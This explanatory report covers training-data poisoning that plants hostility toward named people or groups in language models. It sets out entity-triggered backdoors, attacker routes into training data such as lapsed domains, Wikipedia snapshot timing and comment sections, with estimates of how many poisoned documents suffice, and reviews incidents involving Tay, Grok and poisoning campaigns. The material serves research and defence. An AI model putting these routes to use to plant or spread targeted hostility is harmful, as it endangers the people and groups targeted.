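# Data poisoning that makes language models hostile to named people or groups: how it works and how it is detected

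## What does it mean to poison a language model against a person or group?

Data poisoning is the practice of adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text, and much of that text comes from people the developer has never met. An attacker who gets text into the training data may be able to make the model belittle a particular politician or demean the members of one religion whenever the subject comes up. The model can seem normal the rest of the time, which distinguishes the attack from the more familiar problem of a chatbot that is rude to everyone.

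### Three stages of training

Developers usually train a language model in stages, each with its own kind of data. NIST (2025), the United States' standards institute, describes the sequence in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as the example.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from raw internet text, which is plentiful but low in quality. Nobody proofreads all of this text because there is too much of it. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens.

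A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model on example requests paired with good answers. These example sets are tiny compared with the pretraining data. Alpaca, a research model from 2023, used about 52,000 examples. Preference training then uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In InstructGPT, the developer first trains a second model to predict those judgements, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well on the second model.

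In pretraining, a poisoned example is a document. In instruction tuning, it is a request with its answer, and in preference training, it is a judgment about which of two answers is better. The datasets for the two later stages are smaller and more carefully curated, but attackers can still poison them because developers often collect the data from many outside contributors.

The poisoning rate is the share of all training examples that are poisoned. In Alpaca's data, 520 poisoned examples make a rate of 1%, but in a dataset a hundred times larger they would make 0.01%. An attacker has some control over the number of poisoned examples, but the rate also depends on how much other data the developer collects.

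In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, where the attacker changes the training procedure and hands over a finished model. A data poisoner has less power, because the victim trains the model with their own code on mostly genuine data.

### Triggers and backdoors

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains its trigger. In the earliest attacks on language models, the trigger was a meaningless string of letters, so the behaviour appeared only when somebody put that string into the input.

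An entity trigger consists only of the target being discussed, with no special string needed. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) define it this way for famous individuals in *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 deliberately backdoored models. Fendley and colleagues use a broader term, "identity trigger", for a trigger that requires no change to the user's question. "Identity" here refers to the mathematical identity function, which returns its input unchanged, not to religion or ethnicity.

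A backdoor with a secret string is set off by the attacker or someone the attacker has tricked, but any member of the public can set off an entity trigger by innocently asking about the target. Most of them will have no idea that anything happened.

(Purists would object to the word "backdoor" here. NIST has a separate entry for "targeted poisoning", which changes a model's behaviour on particular inputs without any inserted pattern, and some researchers who study attacks on named people concede that this is the stricter label. They say "backdoor" anyway, and so does most of the work on entity triggers.)

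### The two-case rule

The cleanest statement of the attacker's aim comes from Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. Write *x* for what the user types, *X*ₜ for the set of all inputs about the target, and *p* for an instruction that nobody types, such as an order to be hostile. The attacker wants a model *M* that behaves like this:

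$$
M(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the answer to } x \text{ with } p \text{ added} & \text{if } x \in X_t\\ \text{the answer to } x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Suppose a user asks a poisoned model to summarise the career of Ilse Varnhoek, an invented journalist who reports on harbour contracts. The answer is fluent and on topic, but it reads as if the model had been instructed to disparage her. It barely mentions her prizes, dwells on a correction she once had to print, and hints that she has a personal motive for her reporting. When another user asks the same model about a colleague at her newspaper, or about baking bread, it answers as an unpoisoned model would.

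The attacker needs the model to be hostile toward the target and answer normally about everything else. A model that insulted everyone would soon be withdrawn from public use, whereas normal answers on other subjects build the trust that makes users believe the slanted ones.

The rule describes an aim, and real models meet it only in part. Some answers about Varnhoek will be neutral, and some hostility may spread to other journalists. The boundary of *X*ₜ is also vague. Nobody can list every possible question about her, so the attacker has to define the set by a description ("discussing Ilse Varnhoek") and hope that the model learns it in training. A question about who broke the harbour story belongs in the set even though it doesn't name her. The boundary is even vaguer for a group, because a surname or a festival can bring the group into a conversation without anyone naming it.

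### Four things that "hostile" can mean

The instruction *p* could ask for many kinds of hostility, and evidence about one kind does not automatically carry over to the next.

The mildest form is a negative tone. Hughes and colleagues count an answer as negative if it criticizes the target's character, competence, companies or conduct, even if every sentence in it is true. Fair criticism therefore counts too, so a single negative answer proves very little, and the evidence is how often such answers appear.

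False claims are a separate problem from hostile tone, because a model can word them pleasantly. A sentiment test might miss "The well-liked reporter, who took payments from a shipping firm", for example. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, treats an answer as defamation if it is both verifiably false and likely to injure the reputation of a living person. The benchmark allows damaging statements that appear to be true, as well as falsehoods about fictional characters such as Varnhoek.

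A model can also abuse an individual without asserting anything that anyone could check, for instance by calling her a fool. Abuse that targets who she is belongs in a different category. An earlier MLCommons document, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), reserves the word "demean" for ridicule, insult or condemnation on the basis of sensitive characteristics such as race, disability, caste or religious affiliation. That definition covers mocking Varnhoek as a member of her faith but not mocking her prose.

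That last case is hate speech, which the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines as communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, "on the basis of who they are", such as their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or another identity factor. Abuse of a single person counts as hate speech if it is based on such a factor. The UN adds that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, and that its own definition covers more than the incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence that the law prohibits. Researchers' definitions also vary. Those collected in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) list different numbers of protected characteristics, but repeatedly include traits that mark someone as belonging to a group.

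The UN's definition of hate speech also excludes communication about states and their offices, symbols or public officials, and about religious leaders or tenets of faith. In their experiments, Yan and colleagues steered models on Joe Biden, the company OpenAI, and abortion. A model could produce hostile text about all three without producing hate speech in the UN's sense.

### Other ways to get a hostile answer

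Suppose someone posts a screenshot of a chatbot viciously attacking Varnhoek. Poisoning could explain it, but so could three other causes that are at least as easy to bring about and don't involve changing the training data.

The first suspect is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application's developer places ahead of the user's words. Anyone who can edit that prompt can add an order to disparage her, and the effect is immediate. (Yan and colleagues point out why a malicious developer might still prefer poisoning: prompts can leak, and they show up when someone reviews the logs.)

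The hostility could also come from a web page. Many chatbots search the web and add the results to their input before they answer. Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for instructions planted in such a page. A page without instructions may also produce hostile output if it smears a person or group and the model includes the smear in its summary.

A model may also produce abuse because the user sought it. Users can do this with a jailbreak, an input that gets around the restrictions on what a model will produce, often through role-play or a similar device. The person who sees the abuse is then the one who worked to obtain it, whereas poisoning affects users who weren't trying to provoke abuse. The distinction can be less clear when a chatbot keeps learning from its conversations, as Microsoft's Tay did in 2016, because the users' prompts then become training data.

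All three causes are in the input, so a simple check is to ask the same model a plain question with an empty system prompt and the search tool switched off. If the hostility disappears, the input probably caused it. If it persists, it is in the model's parameters, but an attacker may not have put it there, because ordinary training text is full of opinions. When Yan and colleagues tested an unpoisoned Alpaca model, it gave negative answers to 10% of their questions about abortion and to none of those about Biden.

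### Counting hostile answers

Experimenters therefore need a rate and something to compare it with. The attack success rate is, in general, the share of test answers that show the planted behaviour. Hughes and colleagues use a version suited to an entity trigger. A second language model reads each answer and labels it negative, neutral or positive towards the target, or "not applicable" if the answer doesn't discuss the target at all. The last group drops out of the sum:

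$$
\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{hostile answers about the target}}{\text{all answers that discuss the target}}
$$

Here is how that works for Varnhoek, with invented figures. The clean control model has had the same training minus the poisoned examples.

| | Poisoned model | Clean control model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions put to the model | 200 | 200 |
| Answers that discuss her | 160 | 150 |
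| Hostile answers among those | 72 | 6 |
| Rate | 45% | 4% |

The poison accounts for about 41 percentage points, and the remaining 4 are background. If the experimenter had divided by all 200 questions, the poisoned model's rate would have been 36%. Yan and colleagues report the share of negative answers among all responses to their test questions, so their percentages and those of Hughes and colleagues aren't strictly comparable. With the narrower denominator, a model that discussed Varnhoek in only four answers, three of them hostile, would have a rate of 75% on almost no evidence, so the raw counts should always accompany the percentage.

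The control model shows whether the poison caused the hostility, but it doesn't test the second case of the rule. To check whether the hostility stays on its target, the experimenter asks the poisoned model about something else, preferably something closely related. Yan and colleagues wrote matching questions about contrasting topics, and for Varnhoek the natural choice would be other journalists. In this literature, "clean" sometimes means the control model and sometimes, as in one of the main results tables in *ToxScreen*, the poisoned model on inputs that lack the trigger.

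### Why so many experiments measure tone

Most studies of poisoning against a named target measure negative sentiment. Safety is very likely part of the reason, because a university can train and release a model that is negative about a politician far more comfortably than one that demeans an ethnic group. The reasons researchers give tend to be more practical. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which tests whether sentiment poisoning survives attempts to clean the data, justifies the choice by citing precedent and arguing that an attacker would plausibly want it. Work on pretraining often uses even milder behaviours as stand-ins. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), one planted behaviour is a switch from English to German, which experimenters can measure during pretraining without further tuning.

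These are sensible choices, but they limit what the results can show about hate speech. Developers train chat models to avoid abusive output, and a negative paragraph about a politician's record hardly tests that training. Poisoning meant to produce hatred of a group probably has to change how the model portrays the group and also overcome the model's refusals. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to disparage a named person and others to stop refusing harmful requests, but their benchmark has no attack that combines the two.

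## Who could put poisoned text into training data, and has anyone done it?

In the experiments described so far, the researchers put the poisoned examples into the training data themselves. A real attacker has to get them there from outside, and for years almost nobody studied that step. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a very large literature assumed an attacker could alter the training set and studied the damage that followed. They examined whether an attacker could alter it at all, and found that for two large image datasets this was possible at a cost of about $60.

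### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge and access. The attacker's goal here is the one in the two-case rule, which is harder to achieve than sabotage. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who want to influence a model's users from those who want to ruin the model. A saboteur can use errors of any kind, but making a model disparage Ilse Varnhoek, the invented journalist, requires poisoned examples that all push the model toward that behavior.

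Most attackers would know very little about the training. Graf and colleagues assume somebody who uses the web as any member of the public does, can't tell which pages a developer will collect, and never sees the developer's code, data or model. Such a person can still learn something from developers who publish their methods, because the programs that filter the data are often public too. (This is an awkward side effect of openness. The developers who let outsiders inspect their training data also tell attackers the most about it.)

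Access varies far more than knowledge does:

| Way in | Stage it reaches | What the attacker controls | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, the attacker's own or other people's | Pretraining | A page, or a passage in one | Site moderators, the crawler's choice of pages, data filters |
| Wikipedia | Pretraining | An article, often for only a few minutes | Editors who revert bad edits |
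| Lapsed web domains | Pretraining | Whatever the old addresses now return | The price of the domains, checks for changed content |
| Shared datasets | Instruction tuning, preference training | Complete requests and answers | A developer has to choose the dataset, and others can inspect it |
| Paid annotation | Instruction tuning, preference training | The answers or judgements that one worker submits | Quality checks, comparison with other workers |
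| User feedback | Preference training | Ratings of answers the model has already given | The mass of honest ratings |
| A job at the developer | Any | Possibly everything | Code review, access logs, colleagues |

An annotator may write the very answers that a model learns to imitate, whereas a comment under a news story is one passage among billions in its pretraining data. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers for InstructGPT. If they shared the work equally, one hostile contractor would have supplied 2.5% of the answers and judgments, a far higher share than an attacker could expect to poison through the open web. Malice is also hard to prove, because an annotator who keeps preferring the harsher of two answers about a politician may simply dislike him.

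User feedback gives an attacker much less control. Users can only rate answers the model has already produced, so an attacker couldn't reward a hostile answer about Varnhoek until the model gave one. Ratings do reach training, though. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and later explained that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. That was an accident, and it changed the model's general manner rather than its treatment of one target.

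Insiders have the best access to training data but the least need to poison it, because they can change a chatbot's behaviour more directly. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's system prompt without authorisation. The change took effect at once, but users noticed it within hours and the company could simply reverse it. An insider who wanted the hostility to last would have more reason to tamper with the training data, where fewer people could notice the change.

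### Lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train on them has to download the images from those addresses. If the owner of a domain stops paying for it, somebody else can buy it and decide what later downloaders receive. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads from it see different content.

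They examined ten such datasets. In each, an attacker could buy expired domains that had hosted at least 0.01% of the images for less than $60 a year in total. Older datasets were worse because more of their domains had expired, but even COYO-700M included expired domains on the day of its release, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it. The researchers bought some of the domains to find out whether anybody still downloaded the images. They returned only an error message, logged the requests and counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have poisoned.

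This attack concerns pictures, and the buyer of a domain can't change the captions. The researchers tested it on a private copy of the data. They planted an error that made a model misclassify a chosen image, which is nothing like a hostile remark about a person.

Their other attack is closer to the subject of this report because it uses text. Wikipedia forbids AI developers from crawling the live site and instead offers them regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article said when it was copied. An attacker who can predict when an article will be copied can insert a false passage just beforehand, and the passage will stay in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later.

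Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits and snapshots that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in this way. They made no edits themselves, and their estimate leaves out bans and limits on how fast one person may edit. They concede that nobody would reach 6.5% in practice. An attacker targeting one person doesn't need to reach that share, since a few articles may hold most of what Wikipedia has on her. However, pretraining experiments have needed far more than a few poisoned documents.

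Other language editions of Wikipedia look more exposed. Of the 35 that the researchers analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Training sets in those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues raise a similar worry about the wider web, where the same number of poisoned pages makes up a larger share of the text in a language with little online. People who speak such a language are often a minority somewhere, so the groups with most to fear from a hostile model may also have the least clean text to dilute an attacker's pages, though neither team tested this.

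Some of these gaps have narrowed since 2023. Six of the image datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, which show whether a file has changed, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download program. Wikimedia, the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

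The bigger change is in the training data. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words that Google used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, but it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open collection of training text behind the OLMo 3 models. Nearly all the rest comes from the general web, which has no official snapshot or community of editors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* gives reason to think that about 250 documents can be enough to poison a model, even in a very large dataset. The practical question is therefore whether an outsider could get a few hundred documents into a modern pretraining set by putting them on the ordinary web.

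### The odds for a comment on somebody else's page

Graf and colleagues tried to answer this for public comment sections. They divided the process of getting a comment into training data into three steps and estimated how often text would get through each one. The whole study was a simulation. They took real pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use as a starting point for training data, and replaced existing comments with their own text in a local copy, so no website received a poisoned comment.

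A page first needs somewhere to comment. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages and detected comments on 3.4% of them.

The comment then has to survive text extraction, in which a program keeps a web page's main text and removes menus and other clutter. Some programs also remove comments. The one that Graf and colleagues used kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

Filtering removes far more. The researchers ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3. Simple rules about features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages. A filter for English text kept 40.4% of those, and a program that scores writing quality kept 47.1% of the rest, leaving 5.5% of the original pages.

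The chance that a comment attempted on a random page ends up in the training set is then

$$
0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013
$$

or about 0.13%. To land 250 documents, an attacker would have to try roughly 250 ÷ 0.0013, or about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which allows for their estimate being too high, and consider that within reach of somebody who posts automatically.

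Most of the 190,000 pages have no comments, and if an attacker skips those, the total falls to about 6,300. But the 3.4% includes every page with a detectable comment section, and many sites require an account to post. In a separate count from the same study, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. An attacker limited to such pages would have to try about 820,000 random pages.

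The poison made little difference to whether pages passed the filters. Poisoned pages passed 5.5% of the time and pages with their original comments 7.2%, which was not a significant difference. Most pages failed at the first step, which applies simple rules about length and repetition, and most of those would probably have failed with their original comments too. The researchers also had a language model revise the planted comments after each rejection. This did not significantly improve the pass rate, probably because the rest of the page affects the result more than one comment does.

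Some developers have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before they train on it. Graf and colleagues also tested how well several kinds of poison survive this rewriting. A meaningless trigger string survived in 6.7% of the documents that contained one, compared with 65.3% for a fluent claim that one company is better than another. An entity-triggered attack on Varnhoek would consist of sentences about her, so rewriting would protect her less well than it protects against the older kind of backdoor.

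Advertisements don't work as a route for poisoned text, even though anyone with a budget can use them to put words on thousands of websites. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. A slot is usually empty when the crawler saves the page, because the visitor's browser fetches the advertisement afterwards. The researchers also loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most advertisements on those pages appeared inside separate frames that text extraction doesn't read, and the little text they found came from the advertising platforms rather than the advertisers.

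The 0.13% figure is rough because it comes from a single set of filters, and the large commercial developers don't publish theirs. Their crawlers may also choose different pages from Common Crawl's. The estimate doesn't account for spam filters on the websites or moderators who delete a comment before the crawler arrives, both of which would lower it. Graf and colleagues also compare 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% and conclude that comments could affect more of the training data than all of Wikipedia does. That conclusion holds only for an attacker who tried every page in the crawl, and the comparison is between a share of pages before filtering and a share of documents after filtering.

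The main estimate used mild text, short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, so it concerns planted preferences. The attempts at revision included some false and damaging claims about public figures, which are closer to a smear. None of the text was hate speech. Openly hateful comments would probably be less likely to reach the training set, since moderators delete them and some developers filter for abusive language, but no one has measured the difference. Graf and colleagues tested how comments that do reach the training set affect a model separately, by training small models on similar text.

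### Has anyone done it?

There is no confirmed public case of poisoned training data making a modern deployed language model hateful toward a group or hostile to a named person. The closest case is Microsoft's Tay, which was a very different kind of system.

Carlini and colleagues looked for traces of the lapsed-domain attack in two image datasets by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one, which its new owner had bought to show advertisements.

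The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence that nobody has done it than it might seem. The companies behind the main chatbots don't publish their training data, so an outsider who catches one of them being unfair to Varnhoek can't look for the documents responsible or train a clean control model for comparison. Most users who see a hostile answer will take it for the model's opinion or a mistake. A developer who did find poison would have little reason to announce it. Still, people have spent years trying to catch chatbots saying terrible things about public figures, and when they succeed, the cause has usually turned out to be something simpler than poisoning.

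### Tay, 2016

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it had praised Hitler and posted abuse of Jews and feminists. Peter Lee, then the head of Microsoft's research division, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* two days after the release that some users had mounted a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, but he didn't say what the vulnerability was.

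Journalists traced many of Tay's worst posts to a function that made it repeat whatever a user told it to repeat, so those posts involved no learning. Tay also made offensive remarks in reply to ordinary questions. Some of the hostility may well have come from earlier conversations, since Microsoft had advertised Tay as a bot that got smarter the more people talked to it. Microsoft never published enough to show how much of it did.

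Tay is therefore only partly a case of poisoning through user input, because some of its output was plain repetition. It also fails the second half of the two-case rule, since it was openly rude about many subjects. Developers of current chatbots generally don't let conversations change the public model immediately. They collect the data, filter it and train a new version later. This gives them a chance to catch an organised campaign, but anything they miss will stay in the model for longer than a day.

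### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French government's agency for detecting foreign interference online, exposed it in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the sites publish about 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites have few human readers, the group suggested that they were really aimed at the programs that collect text for language models, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

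In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims from the network, including one that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned the social network Truth Social. About a third of the answers repeated the false claim in question. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in a study for Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They concluded that chatbots used the network mainly when there were few other sources on the subject.

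The two results conflict less than they appear to. NewsGuard wrote some of its prompts to assume the claim was true and others as a propagandist would, asking for an article about it, so its figure partly measures how willing chatbots are to go along with such requests. The lower figure is probably a better estimate of what an ordinary user would see.

Neither study shows that poisoned training data caused the answers. Several of the chatbots linked to Pravda pages, so they had found those pages through live search. The articles may also be in the training data, and with millions of them it would be surprising if none were. Separating the effects of search and training data would require testing the chatbots with search switched off and comparing them with a control model trained without the network's pages, which only the developers could produce. The studies measured false claims, some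 of them about named people, and provide little evidence about hostile tone or hate speech.

### The campaigns of 2026

Most poisoners try to go unnoticed, but several groups announced themselves in 2026. The best known is r/poisonai, a Reddit forum where members post absurd falsehoods and confirm each other's stories in a serious tone. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that it had 46,000 followers seven months after it was created in January.

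Its great success came in the summer, when DuckDuckGo's search assistant for a while told people who asked about Donald Trump that he had died of rabies. The assistant appears to have taken the claim from web pages it retrieved rather than from training, although AdNews described the language model as having "absorbed" it. The Russian-language outlet RTVI, in *Обманутый пользователями соцсети ИИ "похоронил" Трампа*, reported that the answer cited an article on a fake local news site, which had filled its pages with generated stories and used screenshots from r/poisonai. The answer also cited a genuine ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, which mentioned neither Trump nor his vice-president.

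The dates also fit live search, because the assistant gave a date of death only 20 days in the past, and developers don't normally collect new text, train a model on it and release the model in under three weeks. DuckDuckGo admitted that somebody had deliberately tricked its assistant and said that it was working on a fix. So live search caused the false answer, and nobody has shown that r/poisonai has changed any model's parameters. The answer made a false claim about a person but wasn't particularly hostile. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the forum because the posts were clearly satire. Most human readers would agree, but the assistant evidently treated the posts as fact.

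Robbie Ford, a researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that companies now pay to influence what AI systems say about their brands, using a technique that works similarly to data poisoning. Whether people call it marketing or poisoning depends largely on who benefits.

Poison Fountain is a sabotage campaign whose organisers ask website owners to feed AI crawlers a stream of generated text and code containing mistakes. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the campaign's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A source told *The Register* that the people involved worked for major US AI companies, though their method doesn't require insider access.

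Of the two campaigns, this is the only one whose path into the data anyone has traced. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three people check 322 documents from the stream, and 68% contained at least one invented fact, misuse of a programming tool or piece of broken logic. They then searched Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026 and found 14 documents from the stream, all collected from the developer's own address. The archives had no record of an independent website that carried the stream.

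Zhang and colleagues also tested whether developers' filters would remove such material. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the prose survived, depending on the filters. A standard set of filters for computer code let through 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, almost exactly the rate for genuine code. The filters check form, so bad code can pass if it is well formatted.

The same team searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, an older public pretraining dataset, and found one page from another tool, Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. Text from such tools can therefore get from a website into a training dataset. The amount was tiny, though, and Nepenthes is mainly meant to waste crawlers' time.

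Nobody knows whether any of this has affected a model, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train one on the material. A large effect from Poison Fountain seems unlikely so far. Fourteen documents is far short of 250, and even that comparison overstates the campaign's strength, because the 250 documents in the experiments all taught the same behaviour, while Poison Fountain produces a different set of mistakes every time. Its output also isn't aimed at any person or group, so even a complete success would make a model worse at programming without making it more hostile to anyone.

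These campaigns are also smaller than the headlines suggest. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 Reddit posts that described some action against AI, and only 4.6% involved data poisoning. The developer had written more than half of the posts on the forum devoted to Poison Fountain. Still, the episode shows that some people have the motive and patience to try. Someone with a more specific target could use the same route.

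### Grok, July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, one of the world's most widely used chatbots, posted antisemitic remarks on X (formerly Twitter). It praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. The posts looked very much like what someone who had successfully poisoned a chatbot's training data would want it to produce.

xAI published an explanation four days later. An update to the software around the model had brought old instructions back into use, and they stayed active for 16 hours. The company had tested the instructions separately to find the ones responsible. Among them were an order not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, and another to match the tone and context of the post that Grok was answering. If a user's post contained extremist views, Grok would pick them up and carry on in the same spirit. xAI said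 that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, and it removed the old code.

By that account, the instructions and the users' posts that Grok was reading caused the behaviour, and poisoned training data played no part. The account comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a few lines of text, and no outsider could repeat its tests. But it fits the timing, because the behaviour appeared soon after the update and stopped soon after xAI intervened. Hostility in the model's parameters would have been there before the update and remained after the intervention.

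None of the instructions that caused the behavior mentioned Jews. The model had presumably learned antisemitic language from ordinary web text during pretraining, as every large model does, and general instructions to be blunt and copy the mood of the conversation were enough to make it use that language. Anyone who can change a chatbot's instructions can do the same in an afternoon. Poisoning the training data takes longer, which may be one reason there is still no confirmed case of anyone doing so to produce this behavior.

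## Why can a few examples change how a model speaks about one target?

A poisoned example, unlike a line in a system prompt, has to change the model's parameters, which thousands of clean examples are changing at the same time. Even so, 52 hostile answers about one target in a dataset of 52,000 may change how the model speaks about that target, because nearly all of the other 51,948 examples are about something else.

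### From a training example to a changed answer

At every point in a text, a language model gives each possible next token a probability. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, added up over the text:

$$
L(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})
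$$

Here *θ* is the model's parameters, *x* is the user's request, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* in the answer, and *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the tokens before it. Suppose a training example calls Ilse Varnhoek's career "disappointing", and the model had assigned that word a probability of 0.5%. The word adds 5.3 to the loss, while "distinguished", at 20%, would have added 1.6.

The gradient of the loss shows how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

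$$
\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)
$$

The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. The step makes the text of the example more probable, whether that text is a smear or a recipe.

That explains how a model learns to repeat an example, but an attacker needs it to answer questions it has never seen. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, works out what a single training step does to the answer to a different question. Call the training example *u* and the later question *o*. If the step is small,

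$$
\Delta \log p(y_o\mid x_o)\;\approx\;\eta\;\nabla\log p(y_o\mid x_o)\cdot\nabla\log p(y_u\mid x_u)
$$

The dot product on the right is positive when the same parameter changes make both answers more probable, and close to zero when the two answers are largely unrelated. When it is negative, training on one answer makes the other less probable.

Ren splits this product into three factors. The first is the gap between the model's prediction and the training text. For "disappointing", the gap starts at 0.995 and falls to 0.1 once the model gives the word a probability of 0.9, so further copies of the same example have little effect. The second is the similarity between the two inputs, measured by how the model's outputs for them depend on its parameters. The third is a correction for what the model already predicts for the later question.

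The damage can stay narrow partly because a training example mostly affects answers to similar questions. A hostile answer about Varnhoek should have a large effect on other questions about her, a smaller one on questions about other journalists, and very little on questions about bread. The clean data also helps to correct side effects. If the poison makes the answers about bread slightly worse, the model's prediction error on the next clean example about bread is slightly larger, and training on that example reduces it. The answers about Varnhoek don't get this correction unless some of the clean examples are about her.

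(The formula covers one small step, and Ren warns that the terms it leaves out can matter over a long run. For fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model, there is some reason to trust it for longer. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the similarities between examples change in size during fine-tuning but keep much the same pattern, and *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) puts an upper limit on how far a fine-tuned model strays from this sort of approximation. Pretraining is another matter, since the similarities have to form there in the first place.)

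### Why the poisoning rate can mislead

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An instruction-tuning dataset has 52,000 examples, about as many as Alpaca's, and 52 of them are poisoned answers about Varnhoek. The poisoning rate is 0.1%. But if only 20 clean examples mention her, the poisoned ones make up 52 of 72, or 72%, of everything that this stage of training teaches the model about her. Call this the target share:

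$$
\text{target share}=\frac{\text{poisoned examples about the target}}{\text{all examples about the target}}
$$

The poisoning rate stays the same if the target is better known, but the target share doesn't:

| Clean examples that mention the target | Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52 | 0.1% | 72% |
| 200 | 52 | 0.1% | 21% |
| 2,000 | 52 | 0.1% | 2.5% |

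The target share only counts examples and doesn't predict an attack success rate. A clean example that mentions Varnhoek once in a list of prize-winners protects her less than a full profile. Clean examples about other journalists probably protect her a little too. The 72% covers only one stage of training, so it leaves out whatever the model learned about her in pretraining.

Still, the arithmetic predicts that obscure targets are easier to poison than famous ones. It may also explain why, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well when the clean data grew more than twentyfold. The trigger was a string that ordinary documents would hardly ever contain, so the poisoned share of documents containing it stayed near 100%. For a president's name, that share would fall as the clean data grew, because more web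 text includes more text about the president. If this explanation is right, the figure of 250 should apply better to an obscure person than to a famous one.

A few examples might also fail to make a model hostile to one particular journalist. A model needs some stable internal representation of a person before it can associate anything with her, and it may have hardly any if her name appeared only five times in the training data. The hostility might then attach to journalists in general, or only to one exact spelling of her name.

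### Famous and obscure targets in the experiments

The obvious test is to plant the same number of poisoned examples against people of varying fame and compare the results. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and the indirect evidence is limited.

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) measured how easily text in the prompt changes a model's answers about an entity. In Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, the answers changed less when the entity and the correct answer often appeared together in the training data. The correlation was only −0.23, and a false statement in a prompt differs from a poisoned training example. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested poisoning directly, using altered training data to make models misjudge the sentiment of texts that contained a chosen phrase. The attack had a substantial effect for every phrase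 tested, but some phrases were easier to poison than others. It is unclear whether fame explains the difference.

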